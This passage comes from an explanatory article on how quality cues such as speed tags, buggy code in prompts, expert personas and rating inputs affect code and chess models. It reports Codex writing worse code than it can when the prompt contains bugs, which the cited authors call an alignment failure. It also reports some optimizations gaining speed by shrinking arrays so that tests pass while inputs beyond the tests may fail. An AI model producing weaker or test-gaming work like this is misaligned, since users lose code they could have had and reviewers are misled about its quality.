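They also tried adding labels only in the last half or last tenth of training. Neither version matched the style scores of the model that had labels from the start. AlphaCode and the models trained on speed tags also got their labels only in a late stage, so their results may understate the effect labels can have.

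A label for good code reduces the influence of a bad prompt but doesn't remove it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that provoked style violations. Labels and filtering limited the violations most, but violations were still increasing for every method after ten rounds of searching.

### Tags for speed

The clearest gains from labels come from Shypula and colleagues, who tagged programs from 1/10 to 10/10 by speed. To build the training data, they ordered each contestant's accepted submissions to a problem chronologically and kept the pairs in which the later program was more than 10% faster, for a total of 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems.

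"Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits" timed programs in a simulated processor because timings on real computers vary too much between runs. When 500 programs were timed against identical copies of themselves on ordinary hardware, the average apparent speedup was 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed 1.91×. Tags based on such timings would have reflected random variation as well as code quality. The simulator gives the same time on every run, but it models only one processor design.

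The prompt included the score twice, once in the request to optimize the slow program and once in the heading above the faster version. Models without tags got a plain request for a more efficient version of the program.

The table shows results for four versions of CodeLlama 13B, an open code model from Meta, on 978 programs from 41 new problems. The last two columns use best@8, where software picks the fastest correct program out of eight.

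| Training | Correct (one sample) | At least 10% faster (one sample) | Speedup (one sample) | Correct (best@8) | Speedup (best@8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.00× | 40.5% | 1.03× |
| All pairs, no tags | 55.4% | 12.8% | 1.52× | 75.5% | 2.71× |
| Selected pairs, no tags | 70.6% | 11.6% | 1.43× | 85.1% | 3.43× |
| All pairs, with tags | 38.6% | 32.0% | 2.95× | 71.0% | 5.65× |

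The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, since both models trained on the same pairs. Tags roughly doubled the speedup, with one sample and with eight. The smaller CodeLlama 7B improved by a similar factor, from 2.21× to 4.86× with eight samples. The prompts also differ slightly in wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since each model had trained on its own prompt.

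The model had learned from both large and small improvements, and without the tag it had no indication of which kind the user wanted.

Selecting good examples helped less than tagging all the examples. The selected set contained 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, with at most four per problem. Using this set greatly improved correctness and raised the best@8 speedup to 3.43×, but slightly reduced the speedup from a single sample.

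This doesn't show that labels beat filtering in general. Selecting pairs by speedup doesn't necessarily select the fastest programs, and the two models trained for different lengths of time. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment on style, filtering did better on the property the labels measured.

GPT-3.5 also produced fast programs without tags. Trained on the same selected pairs, it reached speedups of 2.70× with one sample and 6.74× with eight. Shypula and colleagues didn't train GPT-3.5 on the full tagged data because of the cost, so it's unknown whether tags would have improved it further.

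Plain requests for faster code produced very little speedup in models without this training. With one sample, the average speedup was 1.00× to 1.05× for three sizes of CodeLlama, 1.20× for GPT-3.5 and 1.15× for GPT-4. The CodeLlama models were base models, so they may not have recognized the request as an instruction. GPT-4 surely recognized it, but although it returned a correct program 93% of the time, only 8% of its programs were at least 10% faster than the original.

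GPT-4's speedup rose to 2.53× without further training when the prompt included four pairs of slow and fast programs similar to the one it was optimizing. Asking for efficiency without examples had left a good deal of its ability unused. The examples brought out some of it, but they also showed GPT-4 specific techniques that it may not have produced without them.

### The cost in correctness

With score tags, the share of correct programs from a single sample fell from 55.4% to 38.6%. The model can't have learned from the training data to associate high scores with broken code. Programs tagged 10/10 were as correct as those tagged 2/10, because Shypula and colleagues had removed every submission that failed the contest's tests.

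The likelier cause is that the model took on harder changes. Without tags, only 23% of its correct programs were at least 10% faster than the original. With tags, 83% were. The size of the improvements differed too. Shypula and colleagues count an incorrect or slower program as a speedup of 1, so if c is the share of correct programs and s is their average speedup,

average speedup = c · s + (1 − c)

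For the tagged model, s is (2.95 − 0.614) / 0.386, or about 6.1. For the untagged model, it is about 1.9. The comparison is imperfect because the two models' correct programs cover different sets of problems, but it suggests that the tagged model was attempting a different kind of edit.

In one of the paper's examples, a slow program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the fast one calculates n(n+1)/2. Small adjustments to the loop will rarely break it. Replacing it with a formula can give a much larger speedup, but the program is useless if the formula is wrong. The model could recognize what a very fast program looks like more often than it could write one that worked.

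Shypula and colleagues offer a related explanation, that asking only for 10/10 leaves the model with few possible solutions to each problem. They tested this on the smaller CodeLlama by comparing six programs per problem requested at 10/10 with two each requested at 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10. Mixing the scores raised the share of problems with at least one correct program from 60.0% to 64.4%. This fits their explanation, but the share would also rise if 8/10 programs were easier to write. Testing six programs requested at 8/10 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

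Correctness also fell when models optimized code for speed without tags. After training on the selected pairs, GPT-3.5's correctness dropped from 80.7% to 59.1%, while its speedup rose from 1.20× to 2.70×. When GPT-4 was given worked examples and told to think about a strategy first, its speedup rose from 1.15× to 1.32× and its correctness fell from 93.3% to 63.1%. A high score tag seems to push the model further toward code that is faster but less often correct, a trade-off that exists even without the tag.

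Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the user can detect failures. Counting a broken program as a 1× speedup assumes that the user notices the failure and goes back to the original. Shypula and colleagues had a median of 104 test cases per problem to catch failures. With eight samples and good tests, the tagged model's correctness was only 4.5 points below the untagged model's, and its speedup was twice as large. A user who had no tests and took the first program would get a broken one 61% of the time.

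A measured speedup may not be one that users want. Shypula and colleagues examined 120 edits by the model whose programs ran fastest, a version of GPT-3.5 trained without tags. In ten of them, the gain came from allocating smaller arrays, which makes a program faster but may make it fail on inputs larger than any in the tests. If a 10/10 tag were based on the same timings, this kind of speedup would count as much as any other, because the timings cover only the tested inputs.

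A developer could label several properties at once, for example with separate scores for speed, readability and memory use. But programs with the best score on all of them may be very rare in the training data, and a model learns rare labels least well. The developer also has to think of every property that matters. Requiring all the training programs to be correct wasn't enough to keep the model's own programs correct.

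### Code with bugs in the prompt

Programmers often ask a model to continue a partly written file. The existing code contains evidence about its author, even if no one meant it as a cue.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested how bad code in a prompt affects Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the model. Codex had learned to predict code from GitHub, so they expected it to continue confused code with more confused code, even when it could write something better. When they put subtle bugs in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap.

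The basic argument for quality cues also applies to this result, except that here the cue makes the output worse. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a larger model has learned that pattern better. This would also explain why the instruction has only a weak effect, since a request for correct code is weak evidence about who wrote the file, while actual mistakes are strong evidence.

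The gap may also grow with size because small models solve too few problems for their scores to drop much. On HumanEval, a Codex model with 12 million parameters solved 2% of problems on the first try, while one with 679 million solved 16%. If the smallest model solved about as few problems in the test with bugs, its gap couldn't have been more than about two points.

Larger models may also be more sensitive to a prompt's details without inferring anything about its author. Li and colleagues randomly swapped variable names in AlphaCode's problem descriptions, which made the problems inconsistent. This barely affected their smallest model's performance but hurt the larger models more. The swaps removed information the models needed for the task. Subtle bugs in a prompt's code could do the same if the new code depended on it.

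Chen and colleagues treat the result as an alignment failure, meaning that the model can do what the user wants but does something else. They expected the problem to get worse with more data, parameters and training. That was a reasonable prediction for models that only predict code, but it doesn't carry over directly to models later trained to produce programs that pass tests, because such training rewards a correct continuation no matter how bad the code in the prompt is.

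*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tests models on prompts where the bug is in the function they have to finish. It flips one operator in correct solutions to HumanEval problems, for example from + to −, and keeps only the changes that make the program fail a test. It then cuts each solution off at a line after the change. Each of the 1,896 altered beginnings is paired with its unaltered version, so the two prompts differ by a single operator.

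But a model can score low on the altered version without imitating a careless programmer. Suppose a function should add up a list, and the given lines subtract each number from a total that starts at zero. An expert who can't change those lines can only succeed by noticing the mistake and returning the total with its sign reversed. An expert who misses the mistake will fail even though the lines they add are good.

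Researchers would have to put a bug somewhere harmless, such as in a neighboring function that the new code never calls, to measure its effect as a quality cue. Any loss of correctness in the new code would then come from the model treating the bug as a sign of the file's quality.

### Promises of correct code

The best-known example of a quality cue in the prompt improving results comes from *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open code model of the same name. StarCoder sometimes answered HumanEval problems with an empty function or a comment telling the reader to insert code. Its developers tried a few prefixes to prevent this. The prefix they report named the file "solutions/solution_1.py" and added a comment introducing the correct implementation of the exercise. With it, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

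The large gain from one line and a file name may have little to do with the word "correct". GitHub contains many exercise files with blanks for students to fill in, and a model trained on them may leave a blank too. A file in a folder named "solutions" is much more likely to contain a finished program. The prefix could have worked by indicating that StarCoder should write an answer, just as the role prompts for GPT-3.5 worked largely by getting it to write out its steps.

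Comparing "Here is the correct implementation" with "Here is the implementation", using the same file name, would show whether the word "correct" makes a difference. Counting the empty answers under each prefix would also help, because if the whole gain came from problems that StarCoder had previously left blank, its code wouldn't have become any better.

The effect didn't carry over to other models. The same prefix made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, which the developers had trained further on Python to make StarCoder. It lowered the score of Salesforce's CodeGen-16B-Mono to 28.1%, although this model couldn't take a file name and was given only the comment. The developers say such prefixes are typically specific to one model. They had also tried several on the benchmark itself, so the reported gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be on new problems.

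Negative comments about code, like the word "beginner" in persona prompts, may be a more reliable sign of quality than positive ones. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write descriptions of functions. It sometimes wrote that the author had just found the function online, or that the solution was not the author's own and the test was badly written. It presumably learned such remarks from programmers' honest comments about their code. People have less reason to say that an ordinary function is correct, and those who do may be wrong.

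Coding prompts often include praise for the model. *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) tested models with a prompt that begins "You are an exceptionally intelligent coding assistant". In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that pick the correct program from several candidates, the training prompt begins "You are an expert judge of coding problems."

A phrase that appears in every prompt can't explain why one model does better than another. In training, "expert judge" came before both the right and wrong choices of the *Aletheia* models, so it couldn't act as a score tag marking the better ones. If a developer later deleted the phrase and accuracy fell, the cause might be only that the prompt no longer matched those used in training.

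### What this implies for coding agents

Most of these experiments used models from 2021 to 2023 that wrote a program in one pass. Current coding agents read whole repositories, run tests and revise their work. With a good test suite, they can catch many of the bugs that earlier models would have left in, so poor surrounding code should reduce correctness less than it did with Codex.

Poor code in the context may do more damage to properties that tests don't cover. An agent that finds duplicated code and vague names throughout a repository may well write more of the same. This isn't always a mistake, because most teams want new code to follow existing conventions, and developers who train agents on repositories may even reward them for doing so. A study of context quality therefore has to distinguish an agent that follows unattractive conventions from one that has become less careful.

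Researchers could prepare two versions of the same repository that behave identically, one clean and one with poor names, repeated code and outdated comments. The agent would get the same task in both. Hidden tests, a security scanner and a style checker would measure its work separately. A third version, with bugs in functions the task doesn't touch, would test whether the effect Chen and colleagues found still occurs when the bugs can't mislead the agent about the task.

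The same experiment could test the line "You are a senior engineer" by adding it to half of the runs. The earlier MT-Bench results give little reason to expect a large benefit, since coding scores fell with expert personas for all three instruction-tuned models, although on only ten questions. The line might still change how an agent works, for example by making it write more tests or restructure code unasked. The researchers would need to count those changes too, because an agent that rewrites half the repository to fix one bug may pass every test and still create a lot of work for the reviewer.

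## Chess models conditioned on a player's rating

Chess is the cleanest test of a quality cue because the label is reliable and the output is easy to measure. Most of the training data comes from Lichess, a website where every rated game comes with both players' ratings, computed from their earlier results. The ratings also cover a huge range of skill, with some players on the site 2600 points apart (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*).

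Researchers can test whether a model plays at the requested rating by having it play a few hundred games against opponents of known strength and converting its score into a rating. Playing strength matches the request fairly well up to about 2100 on Lichess, but falls short above that unless the software adds search. Requests for strong or weak play had no effect on one model, because it had learned to follow text only from strong players' games.

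### From separate networks to text prompts

The simplest way to get play at a given level is to train a separate network for it. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a family of networks that predict the move a human will play rather than the best move. There are nine, from Maia-1100 to Maia-1900, each trained only on Lichess games by players near that rating. Users set the level by choosing a network, and none of the networks takes a rating as input, so the level depends on the training data rather than on a cue. Because each network is trained on a single level, Maia is a useful comparison for models conditioned on rating.

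The drawback is that the Maia networks are trained independently. Tang and colleagues note that one network may find the right move in a position, the network for the next higher rating level may blunder, and the one above that may find the right move again. Maia also doesn't take the opponent's rating into account, although people may well play differently against someone much stronger.

Maia-2 covers all levels with one network. It sorts each player into a band: up to 1000, then steps of 100 points up to 2000, then everything above 2000. The network turns the position into a set of features and combines them using attention, a mechanism that gives some features more weight than others. The weights depend partly on vectors called queries, and Maia-2 shifts the queries according to the players' bands:

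Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) · W*

Here e_a and e_o are learned vectors for the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a learned matrix. The requested rating therefore changes which features of the position matter most. Tang and colleagues grouped ratings into bands because people's play doesn't change in proportion to their rating. But the network then receives the same input whether the requested rating is 2050 or 2800.

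Maia-2's probability of playing the correct move rose steadily with the requested rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia networks. The test is strict, because a single dip at any rating level disqualifies a position.

Allie, the model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained on Lichess games, represents a player's rating as a blend of a "weak" vector (500) and a "strong" one (3000), rather than sorting ratings into bands. For a rating k, the weak vector's weight is γ = (3000 − k)/2500 and the strong vector's is 1 − γ. At a rating of 2000, γ is 0.4, so the input is 0.4 of the weak vector plus 0.6 of the strong one.

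The formula also accepts ratings that no player has. For 3500, γ is −500/2500, or −0.2, which gives

e_3500 = −0.2 · e_weak + 1.2 · e_strong = e_strong + 0.2 · (e_strong − e_weak)

This vector lies past the strong end of the line by a fifth of the distance between the two ends. Allie never received such an input in training, so its training didn't determine how it should respond. It might play a little better, about the same or much worse. Even in the best case, the vector only extends the direction in which skill increased during training and can't supply chess ability that the network lacks.

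Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues present in *Chessformer* (2026), uses the same kind of blend with different end points. Litman's (2026) study of the network's internal computation, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the weight of the weak vector as (5000 − k)/5000, where k is the requested rating, so the weak end is a rating of 0 and the strong end is 5000. A request for 2000 is 0.6 weak, and a request for 3500 is 0.3 weak, which looks like an ordinary mixture.

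However, the request for 3500 is no safer in Maia-3 than in Allie. Both formulas place ratings along a straight line, and moving the end points further apart only changes how the line is labelled. Litman describes 700 to 2500 as most of Maia-3's training range, and the weight of the strong vector rises from 0.14 to 0.5 over that span. Maia-3's "strong" vector is itself an extrapolation, because it corresponds to a rating of 5000 and nobody has a rating near that.

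Both models also depended on rebalancing the data, since most Lichess games are between mid-level players. Zhang and colleagues removed games from the common levels until each 100-point rating range had roughly the same number. Maia-3's developers resampled blitz games (a few minutes per player) from January 2023 to July 2025 so that all levels appeared equally often. Without rebalancing, the highest ratings would be rare in the training data, and models learn rare labels least well.

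*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets the user state the rating in ordinary language. The model builds on a network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, and leaves that network's parameters fixed. A language model encodes the prompt, and a trainable branch uses the encoding to add corrections to the engine network's calculations at each layer. The corrections start at zero, so before training UniMaia plays exactly like the engine network. Siu and Istead made the training prompts by filling 2,208 templates with ratings, titles, openings and other details from real games, so the ratings in them were computed labels rather than players' claims about their own skill.

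The table shows what happens to a request for 2800 in each system.

| System | How the user requests a rating | What a request for 2800 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Choice of network | Maia-1900 |
| Maia-2 | Rating band | The band above 2000 |
| Allie | Blend of two vectors | 8% weak, 92% strong |
| Maia-3 | Blend of two vectors | 44% weak, 56% strong |
| UniMaia | Text prompt | The number 2800 in a sentence |

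### Matching moves and winning games

Developers of these models mostly report move-matching accuracy, how often a model's most probable move is the one the human played. It measures imitation rather than playing strength. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Maia-2 matched 53.9% of the moves of the strongest group of players, while the engine Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, matched at most 44.6%.

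Accuracy shows whether a model has learned how play differs between levels. Maia-1100 matched 51.5% of moves in the weakest of Tang and colleagues' three groups and 45.9% in the strongest, while Maia-1900 matched 48.5% in the weakest and 53.2% in the strongest. The differences between levels are therefore real and can be learned, although they affect only a minority of moves.

A small difference in accuracy can still accompany a large difference in playing strength, because one bad mistake can lose a game. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model plays like a 2500-rated player on 98% of its moves and blunders on the other 2%. Over 40 moves, it would blunder at least once in about 55% of its games.

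Rating scales are another source of confusion. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measures strength in games against Stockfish with its strength limited to a setting of 2000. If S is the model's score per game, with a draw counting as half, then

rating = 2000 + 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

One of Badanin's models won 139 games, drew 283 and lost 577, scoring 0.281 points per game. That gives it a rating of 1837 on Stockfish's own scale. Badanin warns that this rating is not a Lichess or FIDE rating.

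The same model's ratings on different scales can differ by hundreds of points. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters that plays without search has a published Lichess blitz rating of 2895, but it reached 2505 in Badanin's matches. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates it at 2682, also based on games against Stockfish but at several difficulty levels.

Zhang and colleagues describe Allie as having the strength of a grandmaster against opponents rated 2500. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 on FIDE's scale, but these opponents had Lichess ratings. By the paper's own figures, 2500 on Lichess is the 99.6th percentile, or about one player in 250. Grandmasters are much rarer, so the result is impressive but doesn't establish grandmaster strength.

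### Strength requested and strength obtained

The best test of whether a model plays at the requested rating comes from Allie's games on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues arranged 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. In most configurations, they set the requested rating to the opponent's rating, so a model that played at the requested level would score 50%. For Maia, they used the network closest to the opponent's rating. The table gives each system's performance rating, the strength implied by its results against those opponents.

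| System | Against players near 1100 | Against players near 2500 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest network | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, moves sampled | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, most probable move, always asked for 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

The average error is the typical gap between the system's performance rating and its opponents' ratings, across the whole range of skill.

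When Allie sampled its moves without search, raising the requested rating from about 1100 to about 2500 improved its performance by 1000 points. It was roughly evenly matched with players below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. At that level, asking Allie for 2500 worked no better than using Maia, whose strongest network was trained on games by players rated around 1900.

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. A model that draws moves at random from its predicted distribution will sometimes play an unlikely bad one. When Allie always played its most probable move, its performance against 2500-rated players rose from 2136 to 2260, closing about a third of the 364-point gap.

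The performance rating of 1799 against weak players needs a different explanation, since this version of Allie was always asked to play at 2500. Against opponents rated near 1100, a performance rating of 1799 means scoring 98% or 99%. A few blunders in a hundred games would keep the rating there no matter how well the model otherwise played. Performance ratings therefore depend on the opponents, and results against players close to the requested level are the most informative.

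The remaining shortfall probably comes mainly from a lack of ability, the fourth premise of the argument for quality cues. Zhang and colleagues saw Allie lose pieces in ways that strong players don't. A strong player works through possible replies before moving, while a network without search chooses after a single pass of computation. The rating can make the network more likely to choose the kinds of moves that strong players choose, but it doesn't replace the calculation they use to tell when such a move fails.

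Newer models come closer to playing at the highest ratings. Badanin set several models to a rating of 2800, or to their highest band, and had each play 1,000 games against Stockfish, always choosing its most probable move. On Stockfish's scale, Maia-2 reached 1657, Otter (a small model that also takes the clock into account) 2021, Allie 2.0 2232 and Maia-3 2271. Nearly the same setting produced ratings more than 600 points apart, so the models' own abilities matter a great deal.

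The 529-point difference between 2800 and 2271 doesn't measure Maia-3's shortfall, because 2800 is a Lichess rating and 2271 is not. Two models without a rating input allow a rough conversion. The DeepMind network was rated 390 points lower in Badanin's matches than on Lichess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates its chess language model, Queen, at 2697 on a scale anchored to Lichess, and a released version was rated 343 points lower, at 2354, in Badanin's matches. If a similar gap applied to Maia-3, its Lichess rating would be roughly 2610 to 2660, which suggests a much smaller shortfall. This is only a guess, since the gap may differ between models.

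Badanin's matches also don't show how much of Maia-3's strength comes from the requested rating, because each model played at only one setting. Litman's data show that the requested rating affects Maia-3's moves. In positions where a player could attack the king and queen at once, raising it from 700 to 2500 more than halved the probability of the most likely piece-losing blunder for three of the four types of piece he tested, and cut it by a third for the fourth.

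### What search adds

Allie uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations from the current position. Its network learned from human games to estimate how likely each move is and who will win. The search uses the move probabilities to focus on plausible lines and the win estimates to judge which of them turn out well. Allie tries 50 continuations per move on average, whereas the strongest engines may assess tens of thousands to millions of positions.

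Fifty continuations for every move raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players from 2136 to 2318. Zhang and colleagues then gave more search to positions where people would think longer. Allie also predicts a human's thinking time t in seconds, and the number of continuations is

N = ⌊c · t⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down and the constant c keeps the average at 50. This adaptive version reached 2528 with the same total amount of computation, 210 points above the fixed version.

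Adding search raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it raised performance against the strongest players by 392 points. Search seems to correct a small number of decisions that lose many games.

Allie's network learned to produce both the probabilities and the estimates of the winner from human games, without a chess engine, so it already knew enough to support much stronger play than it produced in one pass. Its estimates correlated with actual results about as well as Stockfish's did, though Allie had the advantage of knowing the players' ratings.

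The requested rating still determined how well Allie played. With the same search procedure, its performance rating was 1196 when Zhang and colleagues asked for about 1100 and 2528 when they asked for about 2500. Search made the model strong enough to reach the higher level without making it much too strong at the lower one. The human players knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected how they played, and many complained about Allie's blunders late in the game.

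### Requests that the training data didn't cover

In CHSM8, a model learned to follow text from examples of good play only. Badanin first trained a network on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. For the text stage, Badanin used 30 million examples, each consisting of one side of a game played by someone rated 2200 or higher. Language models wrote five descriptions of each player's style from the moves and from measured features such as trades, castling and pawn advances. The network then learned to predict the player's moves from the position and a description.

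The resulting model uses the text. It castled queenside in 13% of its games without a prompt and in 89% with the prompt "castle queenside and storm the enemy king with your pawns".

Requests for strong or weak play, however, did not measurably change the model's strength. Without a prompt, its rating on Stockfish's scale was 1794, and even "play like an 800 rated player" and "play badly on purpose" gave ratings within the margin of error of that figure. Badanin played 300 games for each such request, which leaves a margin of roughly 40 points either way, so the test could have missed a small effect but not a drop to anywhere near 800.

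An earlier version of the model gave the same result. Eight prompts for strong play produced ratings from 1765 to 1836, and eight for weak play produced ratings from 1778 to 1839. Without a prompt, the model's rating was 1828.

Badanin's explanation is that every described player was strong, so the training data never paired a description with weak play. On this account, the argument for quality cues fails at its first premise, that the training data vary in quality. The descriptions may also have contributed, because they covered style and the features supplied to the language models didn't include a rating. Adding weak players might therefore not have been enough if the descriptions still didn't cover skill. The earlier version had short rating labels alongside the descriptions, but those ratings also started at 2200.

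Two prompts that named concrete bad moves did lower the model's strength. It fell by 189 points, to 1605, with "move instantly without thinking and ignore every threat" and by 157 points, to 1637, with "bring your queen out early and push random pawns". Both drops are well outside the margin of error. Strong players sometimes bring the queen out early or advance many pawns, so the model could have learned what those words mean from their games, but it had no similar way to learn what "badly" means. It's less clear why the prompt about ignoring threats worked, though it may resemble descriptions of reckless attacks.

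Giving GPT-3.5 the persona of a math rookie lowered its accuracy, and one explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask. Unlike chatbots, CHSM8 has had no general training in following instructions. It learned only which moves go with which descriptions, so even an explicit request to play badly has no effect.

A cue can lower a model's playing strength even when it was associated with good results in the training data. When Badanin asked the model to "attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative", its rating fell from 1792 to 1752. After further training to follow descriptions more closely, it fell from 1797 to 1647. Sacrifices weren't a sign of weak play in the training games, where the players who made them won 53.8% of the time. Good players usually sacrifice when they have calculated that it will work, but the model copied their sacrifices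 without doing the calculation, and Stockfish exploited this.

Naming a top player in the prompt had a small effect on CHSM8's moves. On held-out games, the model matched 56.2% of a player's moves when the prompt gave that player's name, 55.0% with another top player's name and 54.7% with no prompt. These figures measure how closely the model imitates a player, not how well it plays. Badanin also trained a related model further on Magnus Carlsen's games. Its rating on Stockfish's scale was 1890 before that training and 1903 after, a difference within the margin of error. Since training on Carlsen's games produced no clear gain in strength, there is little reason to expect one from his name in a prompt.

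UniMaia's training data include much weaker players than CHSM8's, and its predicted moves change fairly smoothly with the rating in the prompt. But the data stop at 600, the lowest rating Lichess allowed. When Siu and Istead requested ratings far below the training range, the move probabilities shifted partly back toward stronger play.

Siu and Istead attribute this to the engine network on which UniMaia is built. That network favors strong moves, and UniMaia produces weak ones by adding learned corrections to it. If the prompt contains a number that was rare or absent in training, the corrections may be too small or of the wrong kind, leaving strong moves too likely. A prompt for a 300-rated player could then produce better chess than a prompt for a 700-rated one. Siu and Istead looked at move probabilities and didn't have UniMaia play games, so the size of the effect on playing strength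 is unknown. They also found that small changes in wording could noticeably alter its moves.

Adding a wider range of ratings to the prompts wouldn't solve this problem, because each rating has to come with games played at that level, and there are none for ratings that nobody has.

### Game records as prompts

The training data of general language models also includes a lot of chess. Databases usually store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format that lists the moves after a header with details such as the players' names, their ratings and the result. A user can write a header for two grandmasters, add the moves so far and let the model continue the game. The ratings in the header then act as a quality cue.

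In *The Chess Transformer*, an early version of this idea, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on game records that began with the result and, in some of the data, both players' ratings. The higher-rated player won 70.9% of the games the model generated. Noever and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had captured the meaning of the records.

That seems too generous, because the result and the ratings both came before the moves. The model could have learned that higher ratings go with wins without learning how strong players move. Noever and colleagues also reported that the generated games mimicked a rating of 2,637. The model had learned to write high ratings, but according to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, it couldn't finish a single game against the weakest Stockfish level because it kept making illegal moves.

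Carlini (2023) noted in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that September, a model had to be designed for chess to play it well. Estimates of the new model's rating varied. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* cites an estimate of about 1750 by Acher, whose 2023 post *Debunking the Chessboard* compared four OpenAI models. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* originally put ChatGPT at around 1000, but a later edit gives the new model 1800 to 2000 "when prompted correctly".

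Prompting correctly mostly meant supplying a game record. A record makes clear that the task is to continue a game, shows the notation and lists every earlier move. It may also include famous names and high ratings. We can therefore learn little about what the ratings contributed from the model's strength with a complete record, just as we could learn little about the effect of the word "correct" from StarCoder's gain with a file name and a comment. In a discussion of *a chess game against gpt 4*, one commenter guessed that mentioning Stockfish might lead to more precise play and asked others to test the prompt.

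Results also depended heavily on the model. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play Stockfish at a low setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well, while the others did about as badly as expected. A game record evidently isn't enough to make a model play well.

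Siu and Istead also used headers to have GPT-3.5 predict human moves. The headers gave the players' ratings and the time limits, and GPT-3.5 matched 55.0% of moves on a test set of blitz games, close to Allie's 56.4%. This shows that GPT-3.5 had learned a good deal about human chess, but not how much the ratings helped or how strongly it plays.

Later tests cover stronger models but were designed to rank them rather than to compare cues. *LLM CHESS* (2025) used an engine whose skill levels have estimated ratings on Chess.com, where the average player is rated about 611. Only OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, did better than that average among the models tested. In *ChessArena* (2025), models chose moves from a description of the current position, and Badanin notes that none beat Maia-1100.

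More recent general models are much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues compared Queen with two that they call Sol and Gemini. The expected scores they report imply ratings of roughly 2070 for Sol and 2200 for Gemini on the scale anchored to Lichess. Each model played only 32 games, so these ratings could easily be off by more than 100 points.

A direct test of the header would change only its two ratings, for example from 1200 to 2800, and keep the model, opponents, openings and notation the same. It would also leave out the players' names so that a famous player's style doesn't affect the result. The difference might be small, so each version would need about a thousand games, which gave a margin of about 30 points in Badanin's tests.

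OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included chess games filtered for players rated above 1800. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned mainly from a similar collection, few of its training games would have had ratings as low as 1200. The model might then keep playing well when given a header with ratings of 1200, as CHSM8 did when Badanin asked it to play like an 800-rated player.

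## What changes inside a chess model when the requested skill changes

A chess model plays worse when its input gives a lower rating, although its parameters stay the same. For example, if the player to move has an undefended rook under attack, the model might move the rook to safety when given a high rating, but push a pawn and lose the rook when given a low one. With the low rating, the network may no longer detect the attack, or it may detect it as before but the information no longer leads to the right move.

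Either way, the network's parameters contain what it needs to save the rook, since it does so at a higher rating. Which explanation is right affects how much we can infer about the model from a bad move and how easily we can recover a better one. For simple facts about the board, such as which pieces are under attack, the evidence favors the second explanation. But a low rating seems to change later parts of the computation, including the evaluation of who is winning.

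### Probes, ablation and steering

As a network processes a position, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. Researchers study them with three main tools:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property, such as whether a rook is under attack, from a weighted sum of activations.
- Ablation removes the output of one component and measures how much the network's final output changes.
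- Steering changes the activations in a chosen direction while the network runs.

Researchers keep probes simple because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, a more complex one may infer features that the network doesn't use. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Ablation and steering intervene in the computation, so they can show whether the output depends on that information.

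### Facts about the board in Maia-2

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations on Maia-2, which adjusts its attention according to the players' rating bands. They ran each position through all 11 bands, giving both players the same rating each time. They kept only positions where Maia-2's top move was wrong at low ratings, changed to the chess engine's best move at some higher rating, and stayed the same at every rating above that. In earlier tests by Tang and colleagues, about 22% of positions showed this pattern. Jiao and colleagues also required the move at the lowest rating to be a blunder, defined as a move that cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.15 million positions qualified.

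They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the current board. Of these, 128 concern a single square, for example whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks, pins, exposed kings and open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the higher-rating move dealt with at least one concept that the low-rating move did not.

For each concept and rating, Jiao and colleagues trained a probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was about 96% after each of the two blocks where the rating enters the network. It hardly varied with the rating (the typical standard deviation was 0.57 percentage points). Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. The activations therefore shift a little with the rating, but the same weighted sum of them recovers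 most of the information.

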